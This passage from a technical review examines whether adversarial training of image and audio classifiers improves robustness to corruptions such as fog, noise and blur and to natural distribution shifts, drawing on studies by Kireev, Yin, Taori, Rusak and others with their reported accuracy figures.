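The best radius in each norm is at most a fifth of the usual radius. Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak to the loss of clean accuracy, as Yi and colleagues did for their own sweep.

A one-step attack is enough for training at such small radii. Kireev and colleagues used FGSM and its l_2 counterpart, and switched to ten-step PGD only for l_∞ radii of 8/255 and above. Training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.3 hours with the one-step attack, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training. They also tested their l_2 network with a 100-step attack and found it much more robust than the standard one. So the gain on corruptions comes with a gain in l_p robustness, but the most l_p-robust network is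 not the best on corruptions.

They repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class, and tuned the radius again.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, l_∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, l_2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
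| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

The gain on CIFAR-10-C is unlikely to be due to chance, since accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points when Kireev and colleagues trained a closely related method with three random seeds. A larger network, a Wide ResNet, gained even more from l_2 training, going from 75.6% to 85.5%. On ImageNet-100-C the gain is at most 0.9 points, and the 0.2-point gain from l_∞ training could be chance. The l_2 network is slightly less accurate than the standard one at the mildest severity on ImageNet-100-C (70.1% against 70.9%) and more accurate at the strongest (27.9% against 25.4%). Much of the 21-point gain that Yi and colleagues found on the full ImageNet-C is probably due to their weak standard network.

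Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could have inflated these numbers. When they chose it using four other corruptions instead (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), they got the same radius in all but one case, and in that case the test accuracy didn't change.

Adversarial training also made networks less overconfident on the corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. With l_2 training, it fell from 16.6% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10-C but rose slightly on clean pictures, from 2.9% to 3.7%. On ImageNet-100-C, the l_∞ network had a higher calibration error than the standard one (12.4% against 10.0%). Low calibration error alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gives all classes equal probability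 is perfectly calibrated.

### Which corruptions produce the gain

Here are the accuracies Kireev and colleagues report for l_2 adversarial training on each CIFAR-10-C corruption, at the best radius and at the usual security radius, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard | l_2, radius 0.1 | l_2, radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
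| Shot noise | 60.1% | 86.4% | 85.1% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Snow | 82.8% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% |
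| Elastic | 84.4% | 86.9% | 82.4% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| JPEG | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% |

Training at radius 0.1 raises accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, but the three kinds of noise account for 86 of the 131 points gained in total. The average over the 12 corruptions other than noise rises only from 80.1% to 83.8%, mostly because of glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. At radius 0.5, the usual choice for l_2 security, that average is 78.5%, which is below the standard network. A network trained at this radius therefore handles noise much better than the standard network but does slightly worse, on average, on the other corruptions.

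Adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog and contrast changes at every radius. Even at 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual radius, accuracy falls from 88.5% to 86.7% in fog and from 76.4% to 72.3% under contrast changes. For other corruptions, the best radius depends on the type. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, so no single radius is best for a model that may encounter both.

The size of a corruption doesn't explain the pattern. All the corruptions in the benchmark are outside the training ball, as the noise calculation in the previous section suggests. The mildest, defocus blur at the lowest severity, has an average l_2 length of 0.43, over four times the best training radius. At the highest severity, Gaussian noise averages 5.3, fog 10.2 and brightness 13.0. Fog is smaller than brightness, yet adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11 points in fog and by about one point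 under brightness changes.

### Low and high frequencies

Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as in a sky that gradually pales, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, as in grain or fur. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies and so has a larger share at high ones. Many kinds of blur remove high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

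On this account, adversarial training makes a network rely on low frequencies and disregard high ones. Noise and blur then do less harm because they mostly damage high frequencies, but fog and contrast changes damage the low frequencies the network depends on. Training would have this effect because a perturbation of fixed length can swamp the faint high-frequency part of a photograph while hardly altering the strong low-frequency part, so only the low-frequency features stay reliable under attack. Consistent with this account, Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a standard network contain more high frequencies than natural pictures do, whereas perturbations against an adversarially trained network have a spectrum like that of natural pictures.

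They tested the account in several ways on CIFAR-10:

- They added a single wave of l_2 length 4 to each picture and recorded the error rate for every frequency. The standard network failed at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest.
- They filtered random noise to a chosen band of frequencies and fixed its length at 8. For noise in the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. For high-frequency noise the order reversed.
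- They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network and trained it in the standard way. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise, and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes.

The filter experiment is the most informative because it changes the network's access to high frequencies without using an attack. It reproduces the pattern of gains and losses, and its average accuracy is 83.0%, compared with 81% for Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Their network had a clean accuracy of only 87.3%, though, and training with a smaller radius would probably have raised its average to about the same level. A fixed filter therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, although it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

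The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" that had the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If networks failed in fog because they were sensitive to low-frequency changes, this training should have helped. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to do without high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in a photograph.

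Contrast may need a different explanation. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average, which shrinks all frequencies by the same factor and leaves no part of the spectrum intact for a network to rely on. Yi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation of fixed size becomes large relative to the narrowed range of pixel values, which seems a more direct explanation. A network that has learned to ignore small differences will also ignore the faint ones in a low-contrast picture.

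The ImageNet results of Rusak and colleagues fit the account only in part. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 5.8% accuracy in fog, compared with 45.8% for the standard network, and 7.8% under contrast changes, compared with 39.1%, much as the account predicts. But it also did worse under Gaussian noise (20.5% compared with 29.3%) and defocus blur (21.4% compared with 38.7%), where the account predicts gains. Its clean accuracy was about 15 points lower than the standard network's, and this general loss explains some of the shortfall, but not the one under defocus blur, which was larger. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity through the Fourier transform of a network's input gradient. They found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on the dataset and architecture as well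 as the training method, which is one reason for caution in extending the account from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

### Why not simply train on noise?

If adversarial training mostly helps with noise, adding random noise to the training pictures seems an obvious alternative. Kireev and colleagues found that the result depends on how many of the pictures get the noise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 85.0% when they added Gaussian noise to half of the training pictures, which is higher than with adversarial training, but only 80.5% when they added it to all of them, which is lower. These figures aren't a fair test of robustness to unseen corruptions, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but the gap between them needs explaining.

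Kireev and colleagues call the cause σ-overfitting, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors with the same σ have almost the same length. On CIFAR-10 that length is about 2.77 for σ = 0.05, the best setting when every picture gets noise. The network therefore trains only on pictures about that far from the originals, and may do worse on pictures at other distances, including clean ones. When Kireev and colleagues measured this network's loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1, it was lowest just under 0.05, so the network handled slightly noisy pictures better than clean ones. Leaving half the pictures clean during training removes most of the problem and raises the best σ to 0.1.

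The problem is worse on ImageNet-100, where adding noise to every training image lowered corruption accuracy below that of standard training, even at σ = 0.001, the smallest level tested. Adding noise to only half the images helped a great deal, but the loss peaked near σ = 0.2, at about 1.6 times its value at σ = 0.45.

Adversarially trained networks showed no such dip on either dataset. Kireev and colleagues say this is partly because adversarial training minimises the worst loss anywhere in the ball, which includes the clean picture at its centre, whereas noise training minimises the average loss over the surface of a sphere. That can't be the whole reason, because their one-step attack always moves the full distance ε, so every training picture lies on the surface of the ball. The size of the perturbations, which they also mention, seems a better explanation. The adversarial perturbations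 have length 0.1, compared with 2.77 for the noise, and a network that is right at a distance of 0.1 will rarely be wrong at the centre. Consistent with this, mixing clean pictures into adversarial training made little difference.

Noise training also lowers accuracy in fog and under contrast changes. With noise added to half the training images, accuracy fell from the standard network's 88.5% to 78.7% in fog, and from 76.4% to 66.3% under contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the loss gradient, which is mathematically equivalent to both adversarial training and noise training when the perturbations are small enough. This reached only 78% to 79% accuracy on average, so the perturbations in the successful runs must have some effect beyond penalising the gradient.

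### Perturbing features instead of pixels

The l_2 norm is a poor measure of visible damage. Under elastic stretching, for example, the average l_2 distance from the original falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity rises from the lowest level to the highest. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a learned perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds two pictures to a trained network and measures the distance between their activations, the numbers that the network's internal layers produce. Its weights come from human judgements of which pictures look alike. Except on noise, LPIPS tracks a standard network's error rate across severities better than l_2 does.

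Adversarial training with LPIPS is expensive, because the attacker has to find a picture that raises the loss while its activations stay within a limit. Write φ for the first layers of the network, h for the rest and L for the loss with the label left out of the notation. With a single layer in the distance, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(h(\varphi(x+\delta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

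Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the activations directly:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\;L\big(h(\varphi(x)+\tilde\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

The altered activations no longer have to come from an actual image, so the second maximum is at least as large as the first. It is also far easier to approximate, with one gradient step in each chosen layer. In practice, the method, called relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the input and several later layers of the network being trained, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each.

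RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, which is 0.7 and 0.4 points more than l_2 training. Fast PAT, an earlier method that approximates the original problem, scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10-C and took 9.4 hours to train, compared with 1.8 hours for RLAT. A better distance therefore helps, but by less than the choice of radius. Fog and contrast changes are still a weakness, and RLAT is slightly worse than l_2 training on both (76.7% and 62.6%).

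### Rival methods at similar clean accuracy

AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, trains on randomly altered images rather than adversarial ones. It puts each training image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its colour levels, mixes the three results in random proportions, and blends the mixture with the original. An extra loss term penalises the network if its outputs for the original and two such blends differ. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, although Rusak and colleagues note that reducing the colour levels looks rather like JPEG damage.

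Rusak and colleagues used a method closer to adversarial training. Their adversarial noise training (ANT) trains the classifier against a second network that generates noise. The generator has no access to the picture, so it is trained to find the noise distribution that most reduces the classifier's accuracy on average. In the simpler version, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In the other, the noise in neighbouring pixels can be correlated, which allows patterns a little like snow. Half of each training batch stays clean, and some of the rest gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier remains robust to it. This attack is much weaker than PGD, which designs a perturbation for each picture, but its perturbations are hundreds of times larger in l_2 norm than those of small-radius l_2 training.

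Clean accuracy affects corruption scores, so the fairest comparison is between networks with similar clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results allow this comparison because several methods have clean accuracy within half a point of l_2 training's.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, l_2 | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix without the extra loss term | 86.7% | 52.3% |
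| Pictures repainted in random artistic styles | 86.6% | 53.7% |
| ANT with related pixels | 85.9% | 57.7% |

The full AugMix method did better still, with 59.3% accuracy on corrupted pictures, and its clean accuracy was also higher, at 88.4%. ANT's lead partly reflects the three noise corruptions in the test, as its generator starts from Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues report results on the full ImageNet-C both with and without the noise corruptions. With a ResNet-50 at 76.1% clean accuracy, ANT raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.4% overall, and from 42.3% to 47.0% without noise. AugMix, at 77.5% clean accuracy, scored lower than ANT overall (48.3%) but higher without noise (50.4%).

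On CIFAR-10-C, l_2 training comes closer to other methods. AugMix scored 86.6% without the extra loss term and 88.6% with it, compared with 83.4% for l_2 training. AugMix's clean accuracy was also 1.4 points higher, which might explain some of its lead but hardly all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a 15-point lead for AugMix over adversarial training, mostly because the adversarial training in their comparison was badly tuned.

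AugMix also improves robustness to high-frequency corruptions without reducing it for low-frequency ones. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on every corruption at every severity. Yin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations. After they removed its brightness and contrast operations, it still raised accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 94.6% and under contrast changes from 82.3% to 95.3%, and it did worse than standard training only on pixelation. They attribute this to variety, since a network trained on many kinds of change can't become robust by ignoring one part of the frequency spectrum.

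Training on noise also gives a little l_p robustness. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks at an l_2 radius of 0.12, which is very small for images of that size. The standard ResNet-50 kept 41.1% accuracy, the noise-trained ANT network 50.1%, and an adversarially trained network 58.1%.

The methods can also work together. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adding l_2 adversarial training to AugMix raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 86.6% to 88.3%. When AugMix included the extra loss term, l_2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.0%, and RLAT raised it to 89.6%. On ImageNet-100-C, adding RLAT to AugMix raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. In 2021, small-radius adversarial training was therefore a useful addition to augmentation but a poor substitute for it. All these networks were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets.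 Kireev and colleagues mention that Radford and colleagues had just obtained large gains on corruptions and other shifts by pretraining on a huge collection of captioned images, but did not test whether adversarial training further improves such networks.

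## Naturally occurring shifts: new photographs, places and sources

Adversarial training does not generally help when the shift comes from new photographs instead of damaged ones. On a fresh set of ImageNet pictures, adversarially trained networks do about as well as their clean accuracy predicts, but their clean accuracy is low, so they do worse than standard networks. They do better than predicted across neighbouring video frames, and some of them beat standard networks on drawings and paintings. Adversarial training also improves recognition of bird calls, but much of that gain probably comes from parts of the training method other than the l_p perturbations.

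### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness unless we take accuracy on ordinary data into account. In their example, one network gets 80% of ordinary test pictures right and 75% of shifted ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

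Their solution relies on an empirical regularity. If we plot many standard networks by their clean accuracy and their accuracy on shifted data, the points usually lie close to a curve. Write β(x) for the height of that curve at clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is its height above the curve:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)).$$

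Taori and colleagues find β by converting each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fitting a line through the standard networks, and converting back. Log-odds give more weight to gains near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to achieve.

For a made-up example, suppose that on the fitted line the odds of a right answer are half as good on shifted pictures as on clean ones. A standard network with 75% clean accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. On shifted pictures they fall to 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. Adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy to 60%, where the line gives odds of 0.75 to 1, or 42.9%. If the adversarially trained network actually gets 50% of the shifted pictures right, the comparison looks like this:

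| Network | Clean accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Adversarially trained | 60% | 42.9% | 50% | +7.1 points |

The adversarially trained network has positive effective robustness, but it is still 10 points less accurate on the shifted data than the network it replaced. Taori and colleagues call this second difference relative robustness. For a network f′ made by applying some method to f, it is

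$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f),$$

here −10 points. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

The drop in accuracy isn't a good substitute for either measure. A network that guesses at random loses no accuracy. On the line in this example, a standard network loses 17.1 points if its in-distribution accuracy is 60% and 8.2 points if it is 90%, though its effective robustness is the same in both cases.

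Effective robustness is the right measure for finding out whether l_p training affects accuracy on shifted data beyond its effect on clean accuracy. But someone choosing a classifier for shifted data needs the more accurate one, so relative robustness is the measure that matters to them.

### New photographs for ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Most were synthetic, but seven were natural shifts, with unmodified test pictures. The team fitted the line to 78 standard networks and compared it with networks that used a robustness method, such as l_p adversarial training, or much more training data.

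The simplest of the seven shifts is ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. People classify both sets about equally well, but every standard network does worse on the new one. Clean accuracy predicts a standard network's score on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so even small deviations from the predicted score are visible. The radii below are those in the networks' names.

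| Network | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50, l_∞ radius 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50, l_∞ radius 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 |
| ResNet-50, low-cost adversarial training | 60.5% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 62.3% | +0.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial with denoising layers | 68.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |

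The standard networks range from about −0.9 to +1.0, so most of the adversarially trained ones are within normal variation. The network with radius 8/255 is slightly above that range, but its 1.4 points don't make up for the 28 points of clean accuracy it loses.

Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. For each synthetic test, they correlated the networks' effective robustness with their effective robustness on the natural shifts, excluding the standard networks. The attacks among these tests were PGD with l_∞ radii up to 2/255 and l_2 radii up to 0.5.

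| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with robustness to l_p attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, YouTube | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.70 |
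| ImageNet-A (pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 | −0.12 |

These coefficients need some caution because they pool very different networks. Several networks with extra training data have high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 without much resistance to attacks, which lowers the correlation. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that training on a perturbation helps. Of all the synthetic tests, brightness changes correlate best with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, yet a ResNet-50 trained on them scored −0.3 there, about the same as its baseline. The individual results for adversarially trained networks are better evidence, and they too show no clear benefit on ImageNetV2.

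ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks with lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 do barely better than chance on it, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training at the usual radii lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy, which moves it away from the range where ImageNet-A accuracy improves.

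This evidence doesn't cover training at small radii. Kireev and colleagues got their best results on corruptions at a fraction of the radius usually used for security, and lost little clean accuracy. The ResNet-50s above were adversarially trained at much larger radii. A network trained at a small radius would probably lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2, though nothing in these results suggests that it would gain any.

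### Neighbouring frames of a video

The high correlations in the table come from a test that resembles an attack. Each video supplies a central frame and up to 20 nearby frames that people have judged to look similar. A network gets credit for a video only if it classifies every frame correctly, so its result depends on the worst frame. Clean accuracy here is accuracy on the central frames alone.

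Adversarially trained networks averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid videos and +4.9 points on YouTube videos. This is the best evidence from ordinary photographs that l_p robustness carries over to a natural change. The l_p guarantee is unlikely to explain the result, since even a small camera movement can take a picture far outside the l_p ball. But if a network is insensitive to small pixel changes, its predictions may also change less with small movements.

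In most cases, the adversarially trained networks still weren't more accurate. Among variants of ResNet-50, where Taori and colleagues could compare each network with its own baseline, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of +4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid and +3.9 on YouTube, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. The standard network was less consistent across frames but started from a higher accuracy, which on ImageNet-Vid more than made up for the inconsistency.

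The single-frame tests don't compare neighbouring frames. They measure only whether a network trained on ImageNet photographs can classify a frame from a video. On the YouTube frames, an l_2-trained and an l_∞-trained ResNet-50 each had an effective robustness of +6.4 points, but most l_p-trained networks again failed to beat their baseline. Training on JPEG-compressed pictures gave +5.4 points of effective robustness and +6.3 points of relative robustness, so a simpler method produced a gain that a user would notice. That gain didn't extend to ImageNetV2, where the JPEG-trained network scored −0.2. The YouTube set's line is also less reliable because the set has only 2,530 pictures and its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

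### Drawings and paintings

Taori and colleagues found the largest benefit on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions that Yi and colleagues excluded from their theory. A network with PGD adversarial training and denoising layers, which smooth its internal activations, had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 points. It was therefore more accurate on renditions than its standard counterpart, despite its lower clean accuracy.

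Much of the gain probably comes from adversarial training itself rather than from the denoising layers. The group that made this network supplied three networks to the comparison, including a baseline apparently without denoising, and all three lie close together, well above the line. The same is true on ImageNet-Sketch.

Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on fine texture, which drawings usually lack, and more on outlines, which they keep. This would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks use high frequencies less. It would also explain why there is no similar gain on ImageNetV2, where objects have their normal texture.

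Even on the renditions in ImageNet-R, l_p robustness correlated only weakly with effective robustness (0.30 across all the non-standard networks). A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by perturbing an image-to-image network, had an effective robustness of +10.2 points. That is less than half the effective robustness of the best adversarially trained network, but the ResNet-50 kept a clean accuracy of 75.8%.

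### The RobustBench comparison

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result for CIFAR-10. They tested networks from the RobustBench leaderboard on CIFAR-10-C and two sets of natural pictures. CIFAR-10.1 contains newly sampled photographs meant to match CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 adds photographs from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three sets.

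This result concerns raw accuracy, so it doesn't contradict that of Taori and colleagues. Croce and colleagues note that networks with higher robust accuracy often have higher clean accuracy too. Extra training data, for example, improves both. Such a network will do better on CIFAR-10.1 even if its l_p robustness contributes nothing. To find out whether l_p robustness contributes, we would have to compare networks at equal clean accuracy, as effective robustness does.

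The correlation also holds among networks that are nearly all adversarially trained, so it doesn't show that adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. Croce and colleagues claim a significant improvement only for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, particularly after l_2 training. They make no such claim for CIFAR-10.1 or CINIC-10, and say their conclusions agree qualitatively with those of Taori and colleagues. Adversarial training at the usual radius lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and will usually also lower accuracy on natural photographs that resemble CIFAR-10.

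### Bird calls in the field

The best evidence for a benefit outside photography comes from sound recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on focal recordings, made by pointing a microphone at one bird, and tested them on soundscapes from stationary recorders. The soundscapes contain overlapping calls and differ from the focal recordings in background noise and equipment. Each network received a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment.

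Heinrich and colleagues measured accuracy with class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, the network ranks the recordings by its confidence that the species is present, and average precision is high if the recordings that contain the species come first. The cmAP is the mean of these average precisions over all species, and a perfect network scores 1.

Their training method adds several things to ordinary training. In simplified form, it minimises

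$$\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x),y\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\,L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\,f_{\theta+v}(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises changes in the network's output caused by a perturbation δ to the spectrogram, and λ balances the two terms. The perturbation comes from a one-step attack with an l_∞ radius of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation of the normalised spectrogram values. The method also perturbs the network's weights by the small amount v that most increases the loss. The baseline used the same data, augmentation and optimiser, but none of the adversarial parts.

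Heinrich and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and AudioProtoPNet, which replaces ConvNeXt's last layer with a comparison against learned example sounds. The table gives both networks' cmAP, after ordinary and adversarial training, on seven soundscape collections identified by their codes in the BirdSet benchmark.

| Collection | ConvNeXt, ordinary → adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary → adversarial |
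| --- | --- | --- |
| PER | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

Taori and colleagues would call this positive relative robustness, which adversarial training rarely achieved on photographs. The only loss is 0.01, and the gain is largest on PER, a noisy collection with many overlapping calls. Heinrich and colleagues chose the radius using an eighth soundscape collection rather than these seven. They found that collections further from the training data tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.43. This is weak evidence, because with only seven collections the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

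It is less clear that the l_p perturbations produced the gain. A second version of the method used perturbations chosen to change the network's internal representation of the sound instead of to raise the loss. On the eighth collection, this version raised ConvNeXt's cmAP from 0.47 to about 0.54 at every radius Heinrich and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.2. Yet attacks of this kind at radius 0.001 had almost no effect even on networks with ordinary training. If such small perturbations are enough for the full benefit, it probably comes mostly from something else in the method, such as the weight perturbations or the extra loss term. The version in the table reached 0.56 at radius 0.1, so larger perturbations chosen to raise the loss may add a little.

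The resulting networks aren't very robust either. Heinrich and colleagues attacked them with ten-step PGD aimed at the loss, and every network lost more than 99% of its performance at radius 0.05, half the training radius. At radius 0.01, the adversarially trained AudioProtoPNet retained about 15% of its performance. The study is good evidence that a method with adversarial components can improve recognition in the field, but l_p robustness at the training radius can't be the cause, because the networks don't have it.

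### Medical images

A hospital that buys a diagnostic network will often have different scanners and patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Researchers seldom test the effect of these differences. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic AI in which fewer than 6% included external validation, such as testing on data from another institution.

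Their own experiment simulates the shift. They trained networks on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound pictures, then tested them on copies with higher contrast and, for ultrasound, also on copies with lower contrast. The maximum perturbations were 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound, in a norm that they describe as commonly l_2. They report that their method, which combines adversarial examples with AugMix-style augmentation, generalised better under the shift than the methods they compared it with, including standard training and adversarial training alone. However, the augmentation included contrast changes, so the networks had trained on the kind of shift used in the test. The result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training by itself, which often lowers accuracy under contrast changes in ordinary photographs.

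*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) raises a more basic objection to expecting a benefit. Adversarial training discourages a network from using "nonrobust" features, even though they help to predict the label, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model. But a pattern that an attacker can easily erase may be stable when no one is attacking, for instance if a faint tissue texture looks the same on every scanner. A network that doesn't use it then loses useful information and gains nothing in return. The paper's experiments compare standard and adversarially trained networks on five medical datasets, shifted by noise, blur, compression and similar changes. Like the contrast experiment, they simulate damage to existing images and don't show how a network would perform at another hospital.

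### More varied training data

The main alternative to adversarial training is to train on more varied data. Taori and colleagues found that only this approach improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, although the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was +1.5 points for a network trained on 1 billion Instagram pictures and +1.1 for the most accurate network in the comparison, which had 300 million extra pictures. The second network's accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The effective robustness of both networks was little better than that of adversarially trained ones, but they were far more accurate on the new photographs because their clean accuracies were 82.7% or more, compared with 68% or less for the adversarially trained networks in the table above.

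On ImageNet-R, extra data raised effective robustness by as much as 29.1 points, compared with 22.7 for the best adversarially trained network. This comparison is less fair because the extra data may have included cartoons and paintings. If so, the network had already seen renditions in training, and the result shows the benefit of that exposure rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who only needs correct answers.

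A larger training set does not by itself guarantee effective robustness. One network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a collection of 100 million were at or below the line on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, and others on as few as 125 of its classes. Clean accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Making a dataset larger without making it more varied may therefore improve accuracy on shifted data only as much as expected from the gain in clean accuracy.

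CLIP, which Radford and colleagues released in 2021, greatly strengthened the case for pretraining. It was trained on a set of captioned images about 400 times the size of ImageNet, and its robustness gains on ImageNet's natural shifts were much larger than those of earlier methods. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) discusses a similar result for classifying buildings and land in satellite images into 62 categories. Leading networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining did well on images from the same years as their training data but much worse on later ones. Other researchers had made significant gains on this task with CLIP-based models.

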